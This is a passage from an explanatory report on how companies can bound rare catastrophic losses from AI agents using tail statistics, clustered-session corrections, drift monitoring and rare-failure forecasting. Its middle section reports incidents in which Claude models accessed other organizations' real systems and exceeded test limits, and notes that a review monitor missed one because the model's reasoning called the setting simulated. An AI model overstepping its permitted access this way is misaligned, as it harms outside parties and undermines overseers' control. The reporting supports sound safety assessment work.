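P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. As *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains, a positive ξ gives a heavy tail, zero gives a light one, and a negative ξ means losses have an upper limit. For heavy tails α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

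Statisticians often estimate α directly with the Hill estimator. They take the *k* largest losses, divide each by the smallest of them, average the logarithms of the ratios, and take the reciprocal of that average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data.

The estimate of α is very uncertain when there are few large losses. Suppose the data above the threshold follow a Pareto distribution exactly, and the estimate is 1.1. With 10 large losses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.88. The mean is infinite at the low end, while at the high end the worst thousandth of mistakes carry only 4% of the harm. With 100 large losses, the interval is 0.90 to 1.33, which still doesn't settle whether the mean is finite.

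The company would need about 450 large losses to rule out an infinite mean. If these are the top 5% of its costly mistakes, it would need 9,000 costly mistakes in total. An agent that makes a costly mistake in 3% of its actions would take 300,000 actions to produce that many.

With real data, analysts must also choose the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves too few losses to analyze. Analysts therefore look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate stays about the same. Chen and Wang show such a range for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where α is about 0.85, but they also cite AT&T stock data, for which no stable range appears.

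Banks have had a similar problem estimating the annual loss they expect to exceed only once in a thousand years. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) calculates that estimating this loss to within 10% from past losses alone would take around 100,000 years of data. The calculation uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the mean is finite.

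### Measured tails for comparable losses

The long-running records closest to agent errors cover operational losses at banks, data breaches and other cyber incidents. Operational losses come from failed processes, human error, faulty systems and fraud.

Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* analyzed more than 47,000 such losses at 89 banks, using data that the Basel Committee, the international group of banking supervisors, began collecting in 2002. According to Chen and Wang, six of Moscadelli's eight business lines had a tail index below 1, but only two were significantly below it. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) found a lighter tail in weekly totals for seven types of event from an Italian database. The index was about 1.63, which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance.

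The usual measure of a data breach's size is the number of personal records exposed. Maillart and Sornette estimated a tail index of 0.7 for this measure in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008). According to *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), an index that low means the largest breach should be about 43% as large as all the others combined.

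In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) compiled data on 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each. For hacks since 2014, they estimated an index of 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the threshold.

The tail index for records must be converted before it applies to dollar costs. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power *b*, the tail index for cost is α/*b*. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of *b*, 0.76 from moderate breaches and 0.3 from data that include larger ones. With α = 0.35, the first gives a cost index of 0.46 and the second gives 1.17. For the same breaches, the implied average cost is therefore infinite under the first estimate and finite under the second.

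*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses actual dollar losses from a commercial database. Of the 132,126 cyber events listed, only 3,792 had both a loss figure and the necessary details about the company. The most relevant category for agents is probably IT processing errors, which includes software bugs and user mistakes. Its 39 losses had a median of $2.6 million and a mean of $86 million. The 57 losses from configuration and implementation errors had a median of $0.8 million and a mean of $19 million. Both samples are very small, and companies may be more likely to disclose large losses than small ones.

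In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims to find more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organizations. Their model implies that an event with 100 times as many victims as the largest one they observed should happen every 206 years on average. But when they refitted the model to resampled data, the standard deviation of this estimate was 621 years.

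| Source | Data | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| *The Modelling of Operational Risk* | 47,000 losses at 89 banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* | Weekly totals of Italian bank losses | 1.63 |
| Maillart and Sornette | Personal records lost per event | 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 47 to 167 large hacks, by records | 0.35 to 0.40 |
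| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 cyber losses in dollars | Mostly below 1 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 cyber events, by victims | 0.74 |

Losses from agents could have lighter tails than these, since many of the cyber losses involved attackers trying to do as much damage as possible. But a company with no data of its own has little reason to assume that its agents' losses have light tails.

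### Too few agent incidents to fit a tail

No public dataset of AI agent incidents is large enough to fit the tail of the harm distribution. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant one, a catalog of 487 public reports. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the reported action, and 81 of those 336 reports involved real harm. Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws.

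Kumar and colleagues could not analyze financial losses because too few of the reports give an amount. Even if all 81 harmful incidents had a dollar figure, the top 5% would be only four incidents. An estimated tail index of 1.1 would then have a confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.4, which includes both catastrophic and fairly harmless tails. The catalog also contains only incidents that people chose to disclose.

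Larger collections cover AI in general and weren't designed to measure financial losses. The MIT AI Incident Tracker had 1,498 incidents in June 2026 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). The tracker ranks each incident's severity, but a rank doesn't show whether a severe incident cost ten times as much as a moderate one or ten thousand times as much. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records in two other databases and kept 695 incidents to classify how people and agents fail together. Insurance claims would be better evidence, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*) point out that there is not yet a history of settled claims for AI agents.

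There are some signs that failures are becoming rarer and larger. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are growing. They compare an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a solar company's 2025 lawsuit against Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If incidents become 80% rarer while the average loss grows more than fivefold, expected harm rises even though the success rate improves.

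### How much past averages can tell us

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that past averages are close to useless when tails are this heavy. His book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that rare events determine the mean, so an informative average requires orders of magnitude more data than people usually have. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied this view to the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19, and concluded that the distribution may have no finite mean.

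In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral disagreed, showing that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, describes the same epidemics about equally well. The estimated tail index was also 0.34 for epidemics above a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, but it rose with the threshold. A power law did fit well above 350,000 deaths, but only 21 epidemics in the data were that large.

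This is a good objection to the claim of an infinite mean, but it does little to make the past average reliable. In the lognormal distribution that Corral fitted, the worst thousandth of epidemics would account for about two-thirds of expected deaths. More than half would come from epidemics that each kill over 8 billion people, roughly the world's population, so the mean, though finite, still depends mostly on events that nobody has observed and that could not happen.

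Another objection is that all real losses have a limit. Nobody can lose more money than exists, and in the Pareto example $100 of the $1,100 average comes from the parts of losses above $1 trillion. Taleb accepts this point, and in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) propose a way to estimate the mean when losses have a very high but finite limit. They transform the data so that the limit moves to infinity, fit the tail with extreme value theory, and then reverse the transformation. The estimate depends on the limit, which usually can't be found from the data because a tail with a distant limit looks the same as an unlimited one until losses come close to the limit.

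Analysts can also cut off the distribution at a chosen level or give it a lighter tail beyond that point. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions both options and acknowledges that nobody can be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. Wheatley and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution with an upper limit fits data on hacks significantly better than one without. They put the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records but expect this limit to grow.

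### What a cap does to the tail

A limit on losses makes past averages useful only if it is low enough. The table applies different limits to the Pareto example with α = 1.1, assuming that any loss that would have exceeded the limit equals it instead. The last column gives roughly how many mistakes a company must record to estimate the average loss to within 10%, at 95% confidence.

| Most that one mistake can cost | Average loss | Share from the worst thousandth | Mistakes needed |
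|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1,100 | 53% | Out of reach |
| $1 billion | $900 | 43% | 21 million |
| $1 million | $702 | 27% | 69,000 |
| $100,000 | $599 | 14% | 12,000 |
| $10,000 | $469 | 2% | 2,000 |

A natural limit such as the company's total value, here $1 billion, barely helps. Capping the loss the agent can cause at $10,000 reduces the average loss by more than half and makes it possible to estimate that average from a realistic record.

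The low cap also makes the tail index matter less. If α is 0.7 instead of 1.1, the average loss is infinite without a cap and $1,094 with a $10,000 cap. If α is 1.5, the average is $300 without the cap and $280 with it. With the cap, a company that can't tell which index is right would still know that its average loss is at most about $1,100, as long as α is at least 0.7.

As with the capped refunds, a success count is then enough to bound the expected loss. If 3% of the agent's actions are costly mistakes and none can cost more than $10,000, the expected loss is at most $300 per action, however the losses are distributed. In the Pareto example, the expected loss is about $14 per action.

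An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays but doesn't reduce the loss. In Xu and colleagues' model, the insurer pays the part of a loss above a deductible, up to a maximum. With a $1,000 deductible and a $10,000 maximum, the insurer pays $10,000 of a $2 million loss and the company pays the other $1.99 million. Stopping the action beforehand does reduce the loss. When they simulated reviewing or blocking risky actions in 1,000 recorded coding sessions, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. They calculated the dollar losses from written rules because there were no real claims to use.

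Permission caps work best for harm that software can measure before an action runs. A payment system can refuse any transfer above $10,000, and a database can stop the agent from deleting more than 100 rows. The harm from an email is harder to cap because a single attachment may contain every customer's records.

A cap on each action also doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that makes 500 mistaken payments of $10,000 each loses $5 million. Many agents can fail at once if they run on the same faulty model, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A company can guard against both problems by also limiting the total its agents may spend in a day, though this will sometimes delay legitimate payments.

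## When past actions do not represent future ones

The rule of three treats every action as an independent trial with the same chance of a catastrophe, both while people review the agent and after they stop. Agents act in sessions, where one misunderstanding can affect dozens of commands, and their models, tools and tasks keep changing. A thousand clean actions can therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would, and some may come from work the agent no longer does.

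### Actions from the same session

Suppose the coding agent took its 1,000 actions in 20 sessions of 50, each on one task with one set of files and instructions. If it mistakes the production database for a test copy at the start of a session, all its later commands in that session are more dangerous. If it doesn't, the whole session is probably harmless, and the company learns little from the fiftieth clean command that it hadn't learned from the first few.

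Other software also fails in clusters, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects reasons for this from earlier work. A program's inputs often change gradually, so once they enter a range the program handles badly, they may stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. A false note in an agent's memory could have the same effect.

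Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same session. When catastrophes are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one action in a session is catastrophic, given that another one was. The variance of the number of catastrophes in a session of *m* actions is the sum of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. It therefore exceeds the variance for independent actions by a factor called the design effect:

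design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of actions divided by the design effect. With sessions of 50 actions and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 actions provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. The 95% bound on the catastrophe rate rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%.

Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. *Conditional cash transfers to retain rural Kenyan women*, the plan for a medical trial, allows for a correlation of 0.025 within clusters of 150 women. That correlation reduces the effective sample size from 3,600 women to 762.

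The table spreads the agent's 1,000 actions over different numbers of sessions, with the correlation still at 0.2.

| Sessions | Effective sample size | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sessions of 1 action | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 sessions of 5 | 556 | 0.54% |
| 20 sessions of 50 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 5 sessions of 200 | 25 | 11.5% |

Longer sessions hardly help, because 20 sessions of any length provide no more evidence than 100 independent actions (20 divided by 0.2). To bring the bound back to 0.3%, the company needs about 216 sessions of 50 actions each.

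### Choosing the correlation

A company can't calculate the correlation ρ for catastrophic actions from a clean record, because there are no catastrophes to compare, but it can measure ρ for ordinary failures. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on the same questions repeatedly, usually 64 times each, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on a benchmark of tasks that require tools and several steps. Even at 0.30, 64 runs of one question give about as much information as three independent trials. They therefore recommend more questions and fewer repeats. In their example, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

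These correlations may be too high for catastrophes. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of complications in pregnancy, severe hypertension had a prevalence of 18.3% and a correlation of 0.334, while uterine rupture had a prevalence of 0.3% and a correlation of 0.005. With a correlation of 0.005, the coding agent's bound would be only 0.37%.

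The design effect is also only an approximation when failures are rare, because it describes how much an average varies, whereas the bound for a clean record depends on the chance of no failures. If catastrophes happen only in a few dangerous sessions, where about a fifth of the actions are catastrophic, an exact calculation gives a bound of 3.1%. If the rate instead varies smoothly between sessions, following a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 1.4%.

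CDC's official statistical report *Health, United States* similarly uses effective sample sizes to adjust Clopper-Pearson intervals. But when a survey finds no cases, the agency's guidelines use the ordinary sample size instead and require an official to review the estimate, according to a presentation to FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods.

If we count whole sessions instead of actions, we don't need to know ρ. As long as sessions are independent, 20 clean ones give a 95% upper bound of 13.9% per session, whatever the correlation within them. A bound that high means 20 clean sessions are weak evidence of safety. If agent B's catastrophes are concentrated in one session out of 400, B still averages one per 2,000 actions, but its chance of a clean record over 20 sessions is 95% instead of 61%.

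Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that failures are independent, seeing a few failures can be more reassuring than seeing none. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time, but its failures come in unbroken runs that average 10,000 actions. It has an 89% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure, because it will probably be between runs the whole time. If the assessor sees a failure followed immediately by a success, the system is very unlikely to be of this kind, because such a system follows a failure with a success only once in 10,000 times. Companies can use this kind of evidence for small mistakes, but not for catastrophic ones such as losing a database.

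### When the agent or its work changes

Even independent actions are useful evidence only if future actions resemble them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count a self-driving car's decisions only within one narrow set of conditions, such as daytime driving in dry weather at urban intersections with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 meters per second, with version 5.2 of the software. A car going 16 meters per second is outside those conditions. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be one model version with the same tools, doing the same type of task in the same repository. Of a thousand past actions, only a few dozen may meet those conditions.

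**A new model version** can be more dangerous without seeming worse. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes training two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a task was impossible. The second version's training left out those exercises and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Tests at the time showed the second version behaving slightly worse, but within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model more prone to harmful behavior. The second version would probably also have had the higher approval rate.

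**New tools and tasks** can lead to kinds of action that the old record doesn't contain. Suppose 1% of the agent's future actions are of a kind that it has never taken before. The record gives no upper limit on how many of those are catastrophic, so the bound must allow for all of them:

0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.3%

A longer record of the old kinds of action barely lowers the bound, which is 1.03% after 10,000 clean actions and still just over 1% after a million. Assuming that every new action is catastrophic is very pessimistic. An engineer with good reason to think that at most a tenth of new actions are catastrophic can lower the bound to 0.4%, but that reason must come from outside the record.

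A company can use its log to estimate how often new kinds of action will turn up. If 10 kinds of action occur exactly once among the 1,000 logged actions, the Good-Turing estimate is that about 1% of the next actions will be of a kind not yet seen. This assumes that the agent's work stays the same, so the estimate will be too low if the agent moves on to more varied tasks.

The company can also require approval for any kind of action that isn't yet on record, which brings the bound for unsupervised actions back to 0.3%. This works only if the software can recognize a new kind of action. Software that identifies actions by command name would treat a catastrophic delete in a production database as familiar, because routine deletes in a scratch folder are already on record.

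Promoting the agent changes its working conditions by removing the reviewer, who may have been correcting small mistakes before they grew. Promotion may also bring harder work. Suppose the agent's catastrophe rate is 1 in 10,000 on easy tasks and 1 in 100 on hard ones, and hard tasks make up 1% of its supervised work. Its overall rate is then about 0.02%, and it has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a catastrophe. If hard tasks become 30% of its work after promotion, the overall rate rises to about 0.31% even though the agent hasn't changed, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 actions is 95%.

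### From simulations to real systems

A new environment can matter as much as a new task. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents involved seven test runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

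Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity, including many unrelated tests and training runs, and found no other case as severe as the seven runs. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but only 9.2 million of those records contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among those, a rate of about one in 23,500.

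When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, with a task that had no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. This figure should be interpreted cautiously, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often such conditions occur in practice. But even a rate a tenth as high would be nearly 2,000 times the rate among the 141,000 test runs.

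Anthropic first said the incidents happened because the models believed their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. One possible cause is that training often takes place in simulations, which may bias models toward assuming they are in one. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so the clean results did not reveal the problem.

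Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything, and says its production safeguards would add protection. But the problem has also occurred without a configuration error. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

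No count of past actions can exclude a system that behaves differently once the counting stops.

### Small transactions and large ones

Seller ratings in online marketplaces have a similar problem. A dishonest seller can deliver 500 phone cases at $10 each, build up an excellent rating, and then take $20,000 for a car that doesn't exist. Cheating on a phone case would have gained the seller at most $10 and put the rating at risk. Honest and dishonest sellers therefore have much the same record on small sales, and the rating doesn't help the car buyer tell them apart.

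An agent can cause the same problem without planning anything. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $50,000 after it has issued 500 refunds of $20 without a bad one. The refunds give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of bad refunds, or an expected loss of at most 12 cents per refund if a bad one loses the full $20. Even if the same bound applied to invoices, the expected loss could be as much as $300 per payment. But the agent may also meet forged invoices and changed bank details, which never came up in the refunds, so the 0.6% bound may not apply.

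AI agents that supervise other agents can also rely too much on a good record. *Trust Between AI Agents (2026)* measured how much agents pay to check a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a partner with a good record 60% to 85% less than they did without memory of that record. If they reduced checking equally for small and large transactions, a bad large transaction would usually go unchecked.

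In the same experiments, the agents that kept verifying hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. The amount of checking should therefore depend on what is at stake as well as on the partner's record. For example, a marketplace can hold a buyer's money until delivery for cars and skip this step for phone cases.

### Reusing evidence after a change

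Discarding the whole record after every change would be safe but wasteful. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to requiring this, since it accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, so the old record should still count as some evidence. It is difficult to decide how much weight to give it.

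Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work this out for a self-driving car that has driven through the winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. In their example the assessor starts with these beliefs:

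- In each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The whole method depends on the second belief, which weather and traffic data can support. In the example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones.

The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% if there is no winter record, and 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

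Confidence then levels off, however much more the car drives in winter. The assessor still sees a 10% chance that summer is more dangerous, and winter driving can't rule that out. The most pessimistic prior assigns that 10% to a car that is excellent in winter and slightly too dangerous in summer. Such a car could have a clean winter record of any length.

More evidence from the old setting can even reduce confidence in the new one, as Salako and colleagues show for a car that moves to a new city. Their assessor is 90% confident that the car's rate of fatal events is at most one per 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that the rate is no higher in the new city. The assessor wants to show that the rate in the new city is below one per 100 million miles. After 75.5 million miles there without a fatal event, their formula gives these results.

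| Clean miles in the old city | Confidence about the new city |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 96.0% |
| 460 million | 97.1% |
| 7.55 billion | 94.4% |

The decline occurs because an extremely long record suggests that the old city is extremely safe for the car, and the stated beliefs allow the new city to be dangerous in exactly that case. Most engineers would find this combination implausible. If they can justify ruling it out, they should add that belief to the calculation. Salako and colleagues consider such odd results an advantage of the method because they prompt assessors to check what they have left out.

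A company can most easily defend the belief that the new situation is no worse when it adds an independent safety check, or when it has tested the system under deliberately harder conditions than it will meet in use. Promoting an agent to unsupervised work usually does the opposite, because it removes a check and may bring harder tasks. A company that wants to reuse a supervised record should therefore supervise the agent on its hardest tasks and let it work alone on easier ones. Even then, the record wouldn't cover a new model version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the system stays the same and leave software updates to future work.

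### Forgetting old actions and restarting the count

A company can instead let old evidence fade. *C-TRAIL (2026)*, a planning system for self-driving cars, does this with a score for how far to trust a language model's advice. The score drifts back toward a neutral value, slowly when the driving goes well and faster after a collision. For an approval record, the simplest version multiplies the weight of every earlier action by a number λ, slightly below 1, each time the agent takes another action. The total weight can then never exceed:

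1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, the record never counts as more than 100 actions, so the bound never falls below about 3%. With λ = 0.999, the minimum is about 0.3%. If the actions come in sessions of 50 with a within-session correlation of 0.2, the last 100 actions count as only about nine independent ones, which gives a bound of 28%.

Slower forgetting allows a tighter upper bound but makes it react more slowly to change. To bring the bound down to agent B's rate of 1 in 2,000, the total weight has to be about 6,000 actions. If an update then makes the agent dangerous, actions from before the update carry more than half the weight until the agent has taken about 4,200 more actions.

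Restarting the count after each update removes the outdated evidence at once. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a similar rule for individual approvals. Under this rule, each approval applies only to the versions of the agent's components, rules and context that the reviewer saw, and lapses if any of them changes before the action runs.

If a company restarts the whole record at each update, the record never covers more than the time between updates. Suppose the agent's model changes every two months, or about 42 working days. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day can reach a bound of 0.007% before the count restarts, but one that takes 20 a day can reach only 0.36%. Both bounds are far above one in a million. Restarting also doesn't help with changes that nobody notices, such as a gradual shift toward harder tasks.

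A quick test after each update could help a company decide how much new evidence to collect. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents (2026)* tests a method for detecting whether an edit to an agent's skills, the instruction files it uses for particular tasks, makes the agent seek out more data. So far the method covers only that one trait and has been tried on 63 public skills. The paper warns that an attacker could use the method to write edits that escape detection.

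### Detecting changes in time

Drift detection means monitoring an agent for signs that its behavior or its work has changed. It works fairly well for common errors. Suppose reviewers normally reject 3% of an agent's actions, and the company raises an alarm if they reject 11 or more of the last 200. This check will give a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true rejection rate doubles to 6%, it will catch the change about two-thirds of the time.

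Catastrophes are too rare to monitor this way. If an update raises the catastrophe rate 500-fold, from one in a million actions to one in 2,000, the company will probably still see no catastrophe in the next 1,000 actions. The rejection rate gives an earlier warning only if ordinary errors become more common too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* therefore recommends reassessing the system after an alarm, for instance by suspending automatic updates and collecting new test data, but not treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the old guarantees still hold.

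Continuous monitoring also requires a statistical test that allows repeated checks, such as the sequential tests Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The ordinary bound holds only if the test length is chosen in advance.

Suppose the company wants to show that the catastrophe rate is below 0.3%. It starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the rate is 0.3% or higher, using 0.15% as the alternative. Each clean action multiplies the money by (1 − 0.0015)/(1 − 0.003), or about 1.0015, and each catastrophe halves it. If the true rate is always 0.3% or higher, these bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the company checks it after every action.

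Reaching $20 takes 1,993 actions without a catastrophe, about twice as many as the fixed-length test, and each catastrophe adds about 460 more. But the company can continue the test after a catastrophe without raising the chance of error above 5%. A balance of $20 is only evidence that the catastrophe rate was below 0.3% at some point during the test. If the agent was doing easy work then, its rate on harder work could be much higher.

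The company can also use this method to detect an increase. It might bet against the claim that the catastrophe rate is at most one in a million, with agent B's rate of one in 2,000 as the alternative. Each clean action now slightly reduces the balance, while a catastrophe multiplies it by 500. If B deletes the production database after 2,000 clean actions, the balance jumps from 37 cents to $184, far above the $20 needed for an alarm. This is the earliest the test could detect the increase, but the alarm still comes after the database has been deleted.

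Real incidents can take much longer to find. Anthropic didn't discover one of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August. It also found that one of its monitors for reviewing past activity would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. That monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it.

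Monitoring what the agent is about to do can give an earlier warning. If the coding agent asks for production credentials for the first time, the software can pause it and ask a person whether to proceed. The company doesn't need to estimate a failure rate to do this, but it does need to know which requests are unusual enough to justify a pause.

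## Ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them

Pausing unusual requests can prevent a catastrophe, but the company still won't know how likely one is. Counting failures in ordinary runs is a slow way to estimate this. According to *SCARCE* (2026), testers need about 10 million independent runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10%. With far fewer than 100,000 runs, they will almost always count zero failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that testers can't use a count of zero to tell a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

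The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure has worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In a sample of 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original model nor the trained one made the mistake. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had made the mistake rarer.

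Several methods provide more information about rare failures from each test. Each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption, and a company has to be able to defend that assumption for its own agent.

### Forecasting from output probabilities

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a certain behavior the query's elicitation probability. This shows how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the one answer it sampled was harmful.

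Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure by asking the model the same question many times. If they have access to the model's word probabilities, they can compute the chance of one specific output in a single pass. For the coding agent, a company could restore 1,000 past situations and, for each, find the probability that the agent would have issued a destructive command. The company would then have 1,000 probabilities instead of just a clean record, and some of agent B's would probably be much higher than agent A's.

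To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n* gives a forecast of the highest score among *n* queries, which can then be converted back to a probability. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values from many distributions follow the same pattern.

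Suppose that, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
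| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast depends heavily on a few scores. If the line had passed through 3 in 100,000 at the one-in-1,000 level, rather than 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.2% instead of 6.5%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities.

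The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Larger samples reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a key term in each. They correctly forecast when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

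The experiment closest to agent behavior used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and self-copying, with 100,000 different sets of instructions for the model. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with a live database.

Many queries together can carry a high risk even when the highest risk from any single query is low. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

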